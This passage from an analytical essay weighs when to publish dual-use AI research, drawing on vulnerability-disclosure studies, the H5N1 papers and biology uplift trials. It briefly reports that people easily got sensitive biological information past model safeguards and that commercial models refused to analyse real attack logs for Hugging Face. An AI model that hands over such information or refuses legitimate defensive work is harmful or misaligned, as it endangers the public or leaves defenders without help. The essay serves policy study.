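| Would it spread? | Quickly through banks, slowly through households | Data on adoption, and judgement about who should bear the cost |

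The team could get most of these answers with modest effort. The questions at the end of the list are the main ones that need judgement, because the weakness that voice cloning exploits is the useful habit of trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that detecting cloned voices might require surveillance of calls and would produce false alarms about ordinary conversations. Suppose a detector catches 95% of cloned calls and wrongly flags 1% of real ones, and that one call in 10,000 is cloned. In a million calls it would catch 95 frauds and raise 9,999 false alarms. The error rates can be measured, but deciding whether phone companies should listen to a million calls to stop 95 frauds takes judgement.

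Given these answers, releasing the weights would help fraudsters more than defenders, while publishing the paper alone looks close to neutral. That balance could change if the method improves, and Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging a whole line of research instead of one paper. Some people objected to withholding GPT-2 on the grounds that its text was too hard to control to be useful for propaganda, but later models soon began to remove that limitation. If the voice method works only on clean recordings, the team should not expect that limitation to last long either.

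### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Suppose the team hears that another laboratory will publish a similar method in two months. Shevlane and Dafoe would not count this as a reason to publish, though many researchers would conclude that withholding is pointless. They do count the chance that attackers will discover the method independently. They think researchers should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every team publishes because it expects the others to, the expectation is self-fulfilling, even if all of them would have preferred that nobody published.

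They also exclude the argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature. This conflicts with a later high-level consensus, described in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), that people should judge openness by its marginal risk. The consensus is more convincing for material that is already public, which no new rule can withdraw, than for future publications, which a rule might still affect. Ignoring the existing literature makes sense mainly as a guard against risk that builds up gradually.

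Disclosing information that is already public can still do harm. Bostrom describes an attention hazard, in which pointing out a known but especially potent idea raises the risk because it saves an adversary from searching through countless ways of doing harm. Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, since an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable.

Shevlane and Dafoe's reply fails when the people whose compliance matters will not follow the rule. A norm among universities does not bind companies, and a norm among American companies does not bind foreign ones. Even if the whole field ought to follow a rule, it may be a bad rule for the part of the field that would follow it. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found separately illustrate this problem, because they lie in the underlying mathematics, which any sufficiently capable group can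 examine.

Withholding a model also fails when the attacker already has an adequate substitute. Commey considers a state that has built, stolen or downloaded one. Withholding the model leaves the state's ability unchanged and may deprive defenders of a useful tool, so it is worth doing only if it prevents enough misuse by less capable people, or enough lasting harm, to make up for the lost defence.

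A general rule can also have different effects from one team's decision. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argues that a rule requiring openness might weaken companies' incentive to invest in research, whereas one laboratory choosing to be more open would plausibly speed it up. A conference committee is choosing a rule, while a doctoral student with one paper is mostly making an individual decision, though her choice may influence what others regard as normal.

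Researchers use these arguments about their own work. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), which measures how easily people can manipulate AI search, defends its publication by arguing that companies already sell this kind of manipulation, that the measurements help defenders more than attackers, and that without them nobody could judge how serious the problem is. The researchers are withholding the templates for generating content. The first argument is much stronger than a prediction that someone else will publish, because attackers can already buy these services. The second is harder to check, because manipulators can also learn from measurements of what works.

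### The unilateralist's curse

When groups decide separately whether to publish, too much can get published even if they are all trying to do good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose ten groups have made the same harmful finding, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The finding becomes public if any one of them publishes it. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. For N groups with an error rate of e, that chance is 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ.

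The problem in this model arises because the most optimistic group decides for everyone, even though none of the groups are selfish and their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high.

The 65% figure assumes that the ten groups judge independently. If they fall into three camps whose members always agree, the chance drops to 27%, and if all ten always agree, it is 10%. Real research groups read the same papers and hire from the same places, so 65% is probably too high for that error rate, but commercial pressure could raise the error rate itself.

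The curse also applies to vetoes. If ten reviewers can each block a harmless paper, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 65%. A company that lets its lawyers, security staff and press office each veto a safety report has the same problem.

Bostrom and colleagues offer three kinds of remedy. First, the groups can share their information and reasoning, although sharing may itself be the dangerous disclosure. Second, each group can require a higher estimated benefit before acting. In one version of their model, a single group should proceed if it estimates any benefit, but when there are four groups, each should proceed only if its estimated benefit exceeds one standard deviation of the estimation error. Third, the groups can defer to a collective decision, such as a majority vote. In the example above, at least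 six of the ten would have to be wrong for a majority to approve publication, which would happen about once in 7,000 cases if their errors were independent. National laws offer limited help, because the country with the most favourable view of a finding is the most likely to allow its release.

The standard objection cites Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access presumably opposed the leak, and a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further, as its title makes clear. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, perhaps because people were otherwise too deferential. They also suggest that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. Who votes matters a great deal for norms that call for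 disclosure, because if only the companies that make a type of product vote on whether to publish evidence against it, the result will be a poor guide to the common good.

### Does publication still favour attackers?

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. Their main reason was that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are harder to fix than code.

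That contrast is less clear now that models find software flaws, because these flaws can be patched. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release.

Landolt and colleagues are nevertheless pessimistic about giving everyone such a model at once. Attackers can now rediscover a flaw easily, and the time they need to turn a published patch into a working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Defenders still have to build, test and ship the patch, then wait for people to install it. In the paper's game-theoretic model, giving both sides the same AI does not help the defender and can make things worse, while giving it to defenders first does help. However, the game-theoretic model assumes that the attacker's path is shorter than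 the defender's, and a panel of language models supplied the estimates of each side's abilities. The result is therefore better evidence that a head start could matter than of how large the benefit would be.

Restrictions can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack on its systems, commercial models refused to analyse the records because the records contained real attack commands. Its staff completed the analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves. Commey, who recounts the case, cautions that nobody has made a controlled comparison or measured how often such refusals happen.

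The 2020 conclusion still looks right for voice cloning and other misuse that exploits trust. It is much less certain for models that find software flaws, where attackers and defenders want the same information and the result depends on who can act on it first. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long capable attackers take to get a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. Without these measurements, any general claim that AI research favours one side is based on weak evidence.

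### What the framework leaves out

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately set aside every benefit unrelated to security, including economic growth, scientific progress, international cooperation and civilian control of research. This is the largest omission in their framework, which they say should be only one input to a decision. The voice-cloning method, for example, might give people who have lost their speech to illness something close to their old voice, so a team could reasonably publish it even after concluding that publication would cause more fraud than it prevents. In the inequality, such benefits count as part of what is lost by restricting publication.

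The framework also concerns deliberate misuse. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest extending it to accidents by replacing attackers with careless users. One difference is that researchers can often prevent accidents by fixing the technology before release, which seldom works against someone who means harm.

Rival developers learn from disclosures, as attackers and defenders do. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can warn the public about a dangerous ability in its own AI. The warning prompts defenders to act, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory has made progress, and the rival may speed up. The laboratories that are furthest ahead lose most from this, so they stay silent more often. Paying laboratories to issue warnings produces more of them, but over much of the model's range it also makes each warning more likely to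 speed up the rival. In the model, warnings still reduce overall risk if the laboratory's only motive is to prevent an accident that would also hurt it. Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing", but public records do not show whether it changed OpenAI's plans.

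Bostrom thinks openness about safety methods and goals is plausibly good, while openness about code and scientific ideas could bring competitors in this race closer together. If making an advanced system safe took six extra months, a developer with a rival close behind might lose its lead by doing that work.

*Thoughts on the weapon of openness* recounts the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's 1989 argument that, in competition over technology, the long-term harms of secrecy outweigh its benefits, so open societies will tend to outperform secretive ones. Anyone who applies Shevlane and Dafoe's framework to one disclosure at a time will miss these harms, because they build up over decades.

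## What evidence from computer security and virus research carries over

Researchers have been measuring how people react to published software flaws for more than twenty years. Virologists have had far fewer disclosures to learn from, but in 2011 and 2012 they argued in public over whether to withhold two papers on bird flu. Enough time has passed to ask whose predictions came true. How far either precedent applies to AI depends mainly on whether anyone can fix the problem once people know about it.

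### Does publicity speed up fixes?

A company that learns privately of a flaw in its software can put off fixing it, because its customers don't know they are exposed. People who favour publishing flaws immediately, a practice known as full disclosure, argue that publicity forces the company to act. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC, a centre that receives reports of flaws and issues public warnings, and SecurityFocus, which ran a security mailing list. Disclosure made companies 137% more likely to release a patch. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days, or by 35 days in a 2010 version of the study.

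A simpler analysis of the data on the blog The Shape of Code (2016) plotted how long the flaws went unpatched and disputed the popular belief that publicity hurries vendors. Both results could be right if people tend to report the most serious flaws privately. Vendors fix serious flaws faster, as Arora and colleagues also found, so privately reported flaws would be patched quickly because of their severity. Researchers can adjust for recorded severity, but adjusting for the finder's reasons is harder. For example, a finder may go public because the vendor has already ignored a private report.

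### Ninety days to fix it

Many security researchers now combine private reporting with a deadline. The best-documented example is Google Project Zero (2019), a team at Google that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies. For more than a decade before the team existed, its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team now gives vendors 90 days. If a vendor releases a fix in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, or up to 14 days later if a fix is about to arrive.

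By July 2025 the team had published 95 of 2,131 flaws before a patch was available, so it counts the other 95.5% as fixed in time. Since February 2015, when it introduced the grace period, the figure is 96.9%, but vendors fixed only 84.5% within 90 days, without using the grace period.

These numbers show that vendors can meet a deadline. They are weaker evidence that the deadline made vendors faster, because there was no comparable set of flaws without one. Google Project Zero reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, but the vendor may have had other reasons to improve. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. Some of the gain may therefore have come from delaying fixes for flaws that others reported, and it would shrink if every researcher set a deadline.

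In July 2025, Google Project Zero began another experiment, announcing that it would publish the vendor, product and deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). The trial also produced a public log of individual fixes. In the 2025 log, *Reporting Transparency 2025*, about a third of the closed reports took longer than 90 days, and three took around 200. The 2026 log, *Reporting Transparency*, listed 57 closed reports by 3 November, with a median of 42 days and only three above 90.

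The apparent large improvement is based on closed reports, which leave out the slowest cases. Another 44 reports were still open within their deadlines, and six had passed the deadline without a fix. Five of those six concerned Google's Pixel phones and Android system. For 46 of the 57 closed reports, the team did not know when the first user's device received protection. Even this unusually detailed record mostly measures how fast vendors write patches rather than how safe their customers are.

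### Does publication bring more attacks?

A honeypot is a computer that researchers connect to the internet to attract attacks. It has no legitimate users, which makes attacks easy to recognise. For *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang collected traffic from 14 honeypots over nine periods of about a week, between November 2002 and December 2003. They matched it against the known attack patterns for 328 randomly chosen flaws. Attackers tried to use only 44 of the flaws.

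The paper gives two estimates of how publishing a flaw affects attacks. The larger, an increase of 0.74 attacks per computer per day, comes from comparing changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on flaws that were still secret. This figure appears to depend on a sign error. Between two periods in January 2003, average attacks on published flaws without a patch fell from 2.24 to 0.28, but the paper counts the change as a rise of 1.96. Recalculating from the paper's own averages gives about 0.27, less than the reported standard error of 0.33. With the same correction, the paper's matching estimate that patching a known flaw prevents 0.48 attacks a day falls almost to zero.

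The smaller estimate comes from a regression that compares each flaw with itself over time, which Arora and colleagues consider more reliable. Publication adds 0.11 attacks a day, and releasing a patch adds another 0.17. Patches can increase attacks because attackers study them to find the flaw, while many users are slow to install them. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch was also released, and 40 days when none was. But in a third analysis, which accounts for the time since each patch, patching a known flaw reduces attacks. Only 44 of the flaws were attacked, too few to establish whether patches increase or reduce attacks.

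*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares attacks on flaws that became public immediately with attacks on flaws that the finder first reported privately. It uses 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for suspicious traffic, at 960 firms. Immediate disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to more firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same. Ransbotham and Mitra write in a summary for an LSE blog that the attacks also ended sooner, probably because defenders put countermeasures in place earlier. An earlier version, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found slightly fewer attacks in total under immediate disclosure.

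Counting attacks can therefore miss some of the harm, because a hundred attacks in the first week will probably succeed more often than a hundred in the third month. The 2015 study also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when many other flaws appeared at the same time, possibly because attackers take advantage of busy security staff. Such busy periods may now be normal. Google Project Zero reported 14 flaws to Apple on 25 August 2026 alone.

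Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, studied a more private route, in which two companies, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, paid people who found flaws and handled the disclosure themselves. Critics feared that details would leak through the protection these companies sold to their subscribers. Among 1,252 flaws reported in 2006 and 2007, attackers exploited 153, or 12%. The paid route made no significant difference to whether attackers ever exploited a flaw. It appeared to cut the risk of exploitation in the first week by about three quarters, and it reduced the volume of alerts by about 28%. The first-week result depends on only 39 exploited flaws and is significant only at the 10% level. The companies also bought different kinds of flaws from those that appeared elsewhere, and the study could only partly adjust for this.

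Ransbotham and colleagues also found that the risk of exploitation in the first week was more than five times as high when a signature, the pattern that a detector uses to recognise an attack, already existed at disclosure. They take this as some evidence that attackers learn from signatures. A more mundane explanation is that a detector cannot record an attack without a signature for it.

Publishing working attack code is a separate decision from publishing the flaw. Research described in Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* found that the timing of such code can favour attackers or defenders, and that attackers were exploiting flaws faster than defenders were patching them in about nine of the 15 months studied. Google Project Zero still releases demonstration code. It argues that its code usually covers only one of the several steps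 an attack needs, and that anyone able to complete the rest could have found another flaw. This argument was more convincing when completing an attack took scarce human skill.

### Two models of when secrecy helps

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) argued that the value of secrecy depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. By this reasoning, soldiers who assume that secrecy protects them and the many programmers who assume that it protects nobody can both be right. Disclosing a military plan helps the enemy a great deal and gives one's own side little that it needs, whereas publishing the code of a widely used program may bring in many people who can repair it. When a disclosure would help both sides a lot, Swire's model points towards sharing the information with selected defenders.

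Swire also explained why hidden defences work better in some places than in others. A pit covered with leaves may stop the first intruder, but later ones will walk round it if they hear what happened. Secrecy is more valuable if:

- the hidden defence is likely to stop the first attack
- there are few attacks
- attackers learn little from each attempt
- they do not tell one another what they learn
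- defenders can change the defence before the next attempt

Mass-market software does badly on most of these conditions, since an attacker can buy a copy and test it at home. If each attempt has one chance in a thousand of revealing how a hidden safeguard works, the secret has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving 10,000. This reasoning applies well to AI, because someone with open weights can test a model's safeguards in private for as long as they like, while the operator of a hosted model can prevent such testing.

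In *Is This Paper Dangerous?* (2010), Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel modelled a similar choice in counterterrorism. A government that discusses a weakness openly may alert terrorists to it, but if the government says nothing, the people who could reduce the weakness may not know that they should.

The trade-off is easiest to see in a version much simpler than theirs. Let d be the chance that attackers find the weakness without help. If they know of it and defenders have done nothing, they succeed with probability v. If disclosure tells everyone and defenders respond, attackers succeed with probability w. Secrecy then leads to fewer successful attacks when d × v is less than w, or

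d < w / v

If a patch would cut attackers' chance of success from 50% to 5%, secrecy is better than publication only when the chance that attackers find the weakness on their own is below 10%. If no defence exists, secrecy is better unless attackers are certain to find the weakness anyway. Coordinated disclosure can do better than either secrecy or publication, because defenders reduce attackers' chance of success before attackers learn about the weakness. It requires a small group of defenders who can keep a secret and fix the problem for everyone else.

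### Locks that nobody can patch

No such group existed for the master-key weakness that Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Labs, published in 2003. Each owner would have had to pay for new locks, so w was close to v and, by the inequality, secrecy is better unless d is very high.

Blaze had a good argument for publishing the weakness in master-key locks. After he published, locksmiths told him that people in their trade had known of the method for years. If dishonest people knew it too, the main group who didn't know was the customers who relied on the locks. An owner who learned of the weakness could at least take the most sensitive rooms off the master-key system. Blaze's argument would be stronger with data on how many burglars knew the method in 2002 or how burglaries changed afterwards, but nobody seems to have collected either. The case shows that there can be a reason to publish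 a flaw with no cheap fix, but not whether publishing this one reduced crime.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that seldom infects people but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. His team sent its paper to *Science*. A team led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had a similar result and sent its paper to *Nature*.

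The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could only advise, and its plan required a way to give the full details to scientists and health officials who needed them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted about a year.

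The plan for selective sharing would have required someone to decide who qualified, keep the details from spreading and reconcile the arrangement with laws on exports and public records. In February a group of mostly flu experts convened by the World Health Organization concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

At the end of March the advisory board met again and reversed its recommendation. It voted unanimously to support publication of Kawaoka's revised paper, and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. The revisions had shown that the risk was lower than some members had thought, and the board had heard more about the possible benefits for disease surveillance. The government had just adopted a policy for reviewing this kind of research at an earlier stage. One of the dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained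 that the organisers had arranged the meeting in a way that favoured publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. Fouchier had to obtain a Dutch export licence before *Science* could publish his in June.

Supporters of publication predicted that the papers would help health officials recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. Opponents predicted that the papers would make a deliberate release easier, or lead more laboratories into work that could cause an accident. Neither group set a date or a measure for judging its predictions, and nobody seems to have checked them systematically.

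No known attack has used the papers, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. With a 19% chance of an attack each year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 14 years. No one can observe what would have happened if the journals had published the shortened versions.

The predicted benefits are just as hard to confirm. When H5N1 spread among American dairy cattle in 2024, scientists checked the virus for signs of adaptation to mammals, including some that this line of research had helped identify. Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, had already questioned how much scientists can infer from such signs, because the same genetic change can have different effects in different strains. Convincing evidence of a benefit would have to show that officials acted sooner because of the two papers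 and that acting sooner prevented infections.

The dispute is better evidence about procedure. The board had to invent a system of managed access in a few weeks, after the work was complete. Fouchier had already announced the result and reviewers at two journals had read the manuscripts, so withholding information could at most have protected the details.

In January 2018, the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans on building horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from synthetic DNA. They wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, and a committee at the journal judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Critics such as the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz replied that smallpox vaccines already existed and that the work could make it easier to recreate smallpox. News reports had described the achievement six months earlier, so rejecting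 the paper would not have hidden that it was possible. No later study appears to have tested the committee's judgment or the critics' warning.

### Where AI disclosures fit

The comparison below uses four features that largely determine whether disclosure helps. One is the quality of the outcome data, and the others correspond to several of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors. The entries for AI are judgements, since few of these quantities have been measured.

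| What someone discloses | Time to fix | Independent discovery | Cost of spreading the fix | Outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software flaw | Days to months | Fairly common | Low, but many users delay | Good on patches, fair on attacks |
| Master-key weakness | Years | Common among locksmiths | High, paid by each owner | Almost none |
| Method for altering or building a dangerous virus | Years, if a fix is possible | Possible for a few laboratories | High: vaccines and surveillance | Almost none |
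| **AI:** software flaw found by a model | Days to months | Increasingly common | Same as for other software | Fair |
| **AI:** way round a hosted model's safeguards | Often days or weeks | Common | Very low, since one company changes its own system | Mostly held by the developer |
| **AI:** way round an open-weight model's safeguards | No complete fix for existing copies | Common | High, since every user must switch | Poor |
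| **AI:** better method of voice cloning | Years, where it means changing habits | Likely among skilled groups | Low for banks, high for households | Poor |
| **AI:** weights of a model that could help build a biological weapon | No recall after release | Depends on who can train a similar model | High | Almost none |
| **AI:** test results that reveal a fault in a hosted model | Weeks to months | Hard without access to the model | Low | Mostly held by the developer |

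The evidence on deadlines applies most directly to faults in hosted models. As with a software vendor, one company can make the repair, it may prefer to delay, and outsiders can set a date for publication. It is reasonable to expect a deadline to make AI companies act sooner, but not to expect a gain of 29 days or to choose 90 days because Google did, since repair times may differ. Retraining a model may take longer than correcting a line of code, while changing a filter may take an afternoon.

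A deadline is much less useful for open weights, because people who want the fault will keep the old version. People often cite the history of open-source software to defend open weights. That history supports the claim that more people will find more faults, but it gives little support to the claim that finding a fault makes the world safer, because in software that depends on users replacing the faulty version. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 also partly resemble the locks, since every organisation that relies on the affected methods will have to replace them.

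A fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, and this probably also applies to AI. Attackers compare patched software with the earlier version, and they could do the same with two versions of a downloadable safety filter. Google Project Zero waits 30 days after a fix is released before publishing details of the flaw, to give users time to install the fix. But Landolt and colleagues report that attackers can now turn a patch into a working attack within hours, so users have much less time than the policy assumes. Current estimates of how long attackers take should not use figures from 2003 or 2007.

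Attackers used 13% of the flaws in the honeypot study and 12% of those in the study of paid disclosure. This suggests that most publications about misusing AI will also attract few attackers, and that a norm should concentrate on identifying the exceptions. These averages do not help with a model that could contribute to a pandemic. Averages are useful when there are many small losses, but a single pandemic could outweigh thousands of harmless releases.

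The absence of an attack since the bird flu papers were published does not show that publishing dangerous biological methods is safe, or that releasing an AI model with similar knowledge would be. A model can also answer a novice's questions, which a paper cannot, so its release may help people who could not have understood the paper. The failure of selective sharing in 2012 does not show that managed access to AI is impractical, either. The virologists had no system for checking who should see the details, and nobody can make a scientist forget a method, whereas an AI company can end a user's access to a hosted model.

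## Measuring the risk a release adds

For most AI releases, nobody has good data on the harm that followed, so a developer has to estimate the marginal risk beforehand, meaning the risk the release would add. Researchers estimate it by testing models directly, or by comparing people who have a model with people who don't.

### A procedure in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a procedure that computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst applies it to one kind of misuse at a time:

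1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence of what an open model adds, given the existing harm and defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to the added risk, perhaps by using AI themselves.
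6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples, which came out very differently.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups and states | Individuals and online groups |
| Existing risk | Skilled attackers already use automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; people used one Telegram bot to make over 100,000 images |
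| Existing defences | Layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms remove known images |
| What open models add | No known case of successful use | Non-experts can target a specific person, and several have |
| Ease of defence | Good, since defenders can use the same tools | Poor, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |
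| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The conclusion about software flaws has held up poorly because it assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would change little as models improved. Attackers have since become much faster at exploiting published patches. The assumption was written down, so readers can see which part of the argument failed.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. Four gave no evidence of marginal risk. One showed that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it cannot show on its own that open models increase it.

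The estimate of added risk can depend on whether open weights are compared with having no model at all or with offering the same model through an API. The added risk over an API will be small if people can easily get round the API's safeguards. The procedure also can't determine whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits and covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

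### Many small additions

Bengio and colleagues warned about a gradual build-up of risk, which a hypothetical rule can illustrate. Suppose the rule allows any release that raises a novice's chance of completing some dangerous task by no more than a fifth, compared with the best open model already available. If the chance starts at 1%, the first release can raise it only to 1.2%. Ten such releases, each within the rule, can raise it to 6.2%.

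Developers have used this kind of comparison when deciding whether to release models. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues concluded in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the model might slightly increase the biological ability available from open models without significantly advancing the frontier. The next developer can compare its own model with gpt-oss and reach the same conclusion.

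This is still the right comparison for a developer deciding about one model, however high the total risk has become. For someone writing a rule that many developers will follow, the total matters more. The rule could require developers to measure risk against both the best open model today and a fixed baseline, such as internet search without AI. In the example, a cap of 3% on the total would allow six releases and stop the seventh. The seventh developer would have reason to complain, because its model added no more risk than each of the other six. The cap would also fail if a developer in another country ignored it.

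A fixed baseline would also make results from different years comparable. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cyber ability by 6 to 10 months, and it has since measured smaller gaps. A standard of "no worse than existing open models" therefore allows much more capable models in one year than in the year before.

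### Trials with people

The most direct evidence for the fourth step comes from uplift trials, the best known of which are about biology. OpenAI and the research organisation RAND each published one in early 2024, and Anthropic ran one in 2025 before releasing Claude Opus 4. Two larger studies appeared in February 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial run by the research group Active Site. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of novices on computer-based biology problems.

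In all five, the comparison group had the internet but no AI model.

| Trial | Participants | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biology experts, 50 students | Accuracy of written answers about stages of an attack, out of 10 | 0.88 points higher for experts, 0.25 for students; neither significant |
| RAND, 2024 | Small teams | Experts' ratings of written attack plans | No significant difference |
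| Anthropic, 2025 | About ten per group | Score for a written plan to acquire a biological weapon | 63% against 25%, each give or take 13 points |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Completing three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6%; ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | 57 novices | Accuracy on eight sets of computer-based tasks | 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |

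The two trials from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. They are fair evidence that the models of the time did not greatly improve people's ability to plan an attack, but neither tested whether anyone could carry out a plan. Kapoor and colleagues suspected that information was not the main obstacle, in which case a model that supplied more of it would not have made much difference.

Anthropic's trial found a much larger effect with a newer model. Its groups were tiny and the company was assessing its own product, but the result went against its commercial interest, since it contributed to the decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The trial supports the claim that the model helped novices write better plans, but like the 2024 trials, it did not test whether people could carry out such plans in a laboratory.

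Active Site tested that in the summer of 2025. Its participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks, such as growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

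Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. But the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

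The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, so more practised users might have benefited more from the same models.

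The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. It provides little evidence about people who already have training. It also did not test whether participants could buy materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the work and had a seat on its advisory board, but the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance, which made it hard to choose a more convenient one later.

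Zhang, Knight and colleagues used models from the same period and found a fourfold gain. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices were generally under less time pressure. A few participants also found some of the questions online. However, the study may understate the risk, since the models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

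The most likely reason the two 2026 studies differ is that models became good at the parts of biology that can be written down before they were much help with the parts people learn by hand. A developer who relied only on written tests would have overestimated the danger from novices, but using only the laboratory trial could have led them to miss how much a model might help someone who already had the manual skills.

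Zhang, Knight and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from the models despite their safeguards. This weakens the case for treating closed models as a safe baseline. If the safeguards on a hosted model barely slow a novice down, the model already adds more risk than it seems to, so releasing similar weights adds less risk than expected.

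### How many people a trial needs

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. If p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 5% to 10%, the bracketed term is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the squared difference is 0.0025. This gives 432 people per group, and a slightly more exact formula gives 435.

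| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 76 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

Active Site's groups were the right size for the first row of the table. The researchers had expected 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters gave lower figures, 12% and 27%, but these were still too high. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

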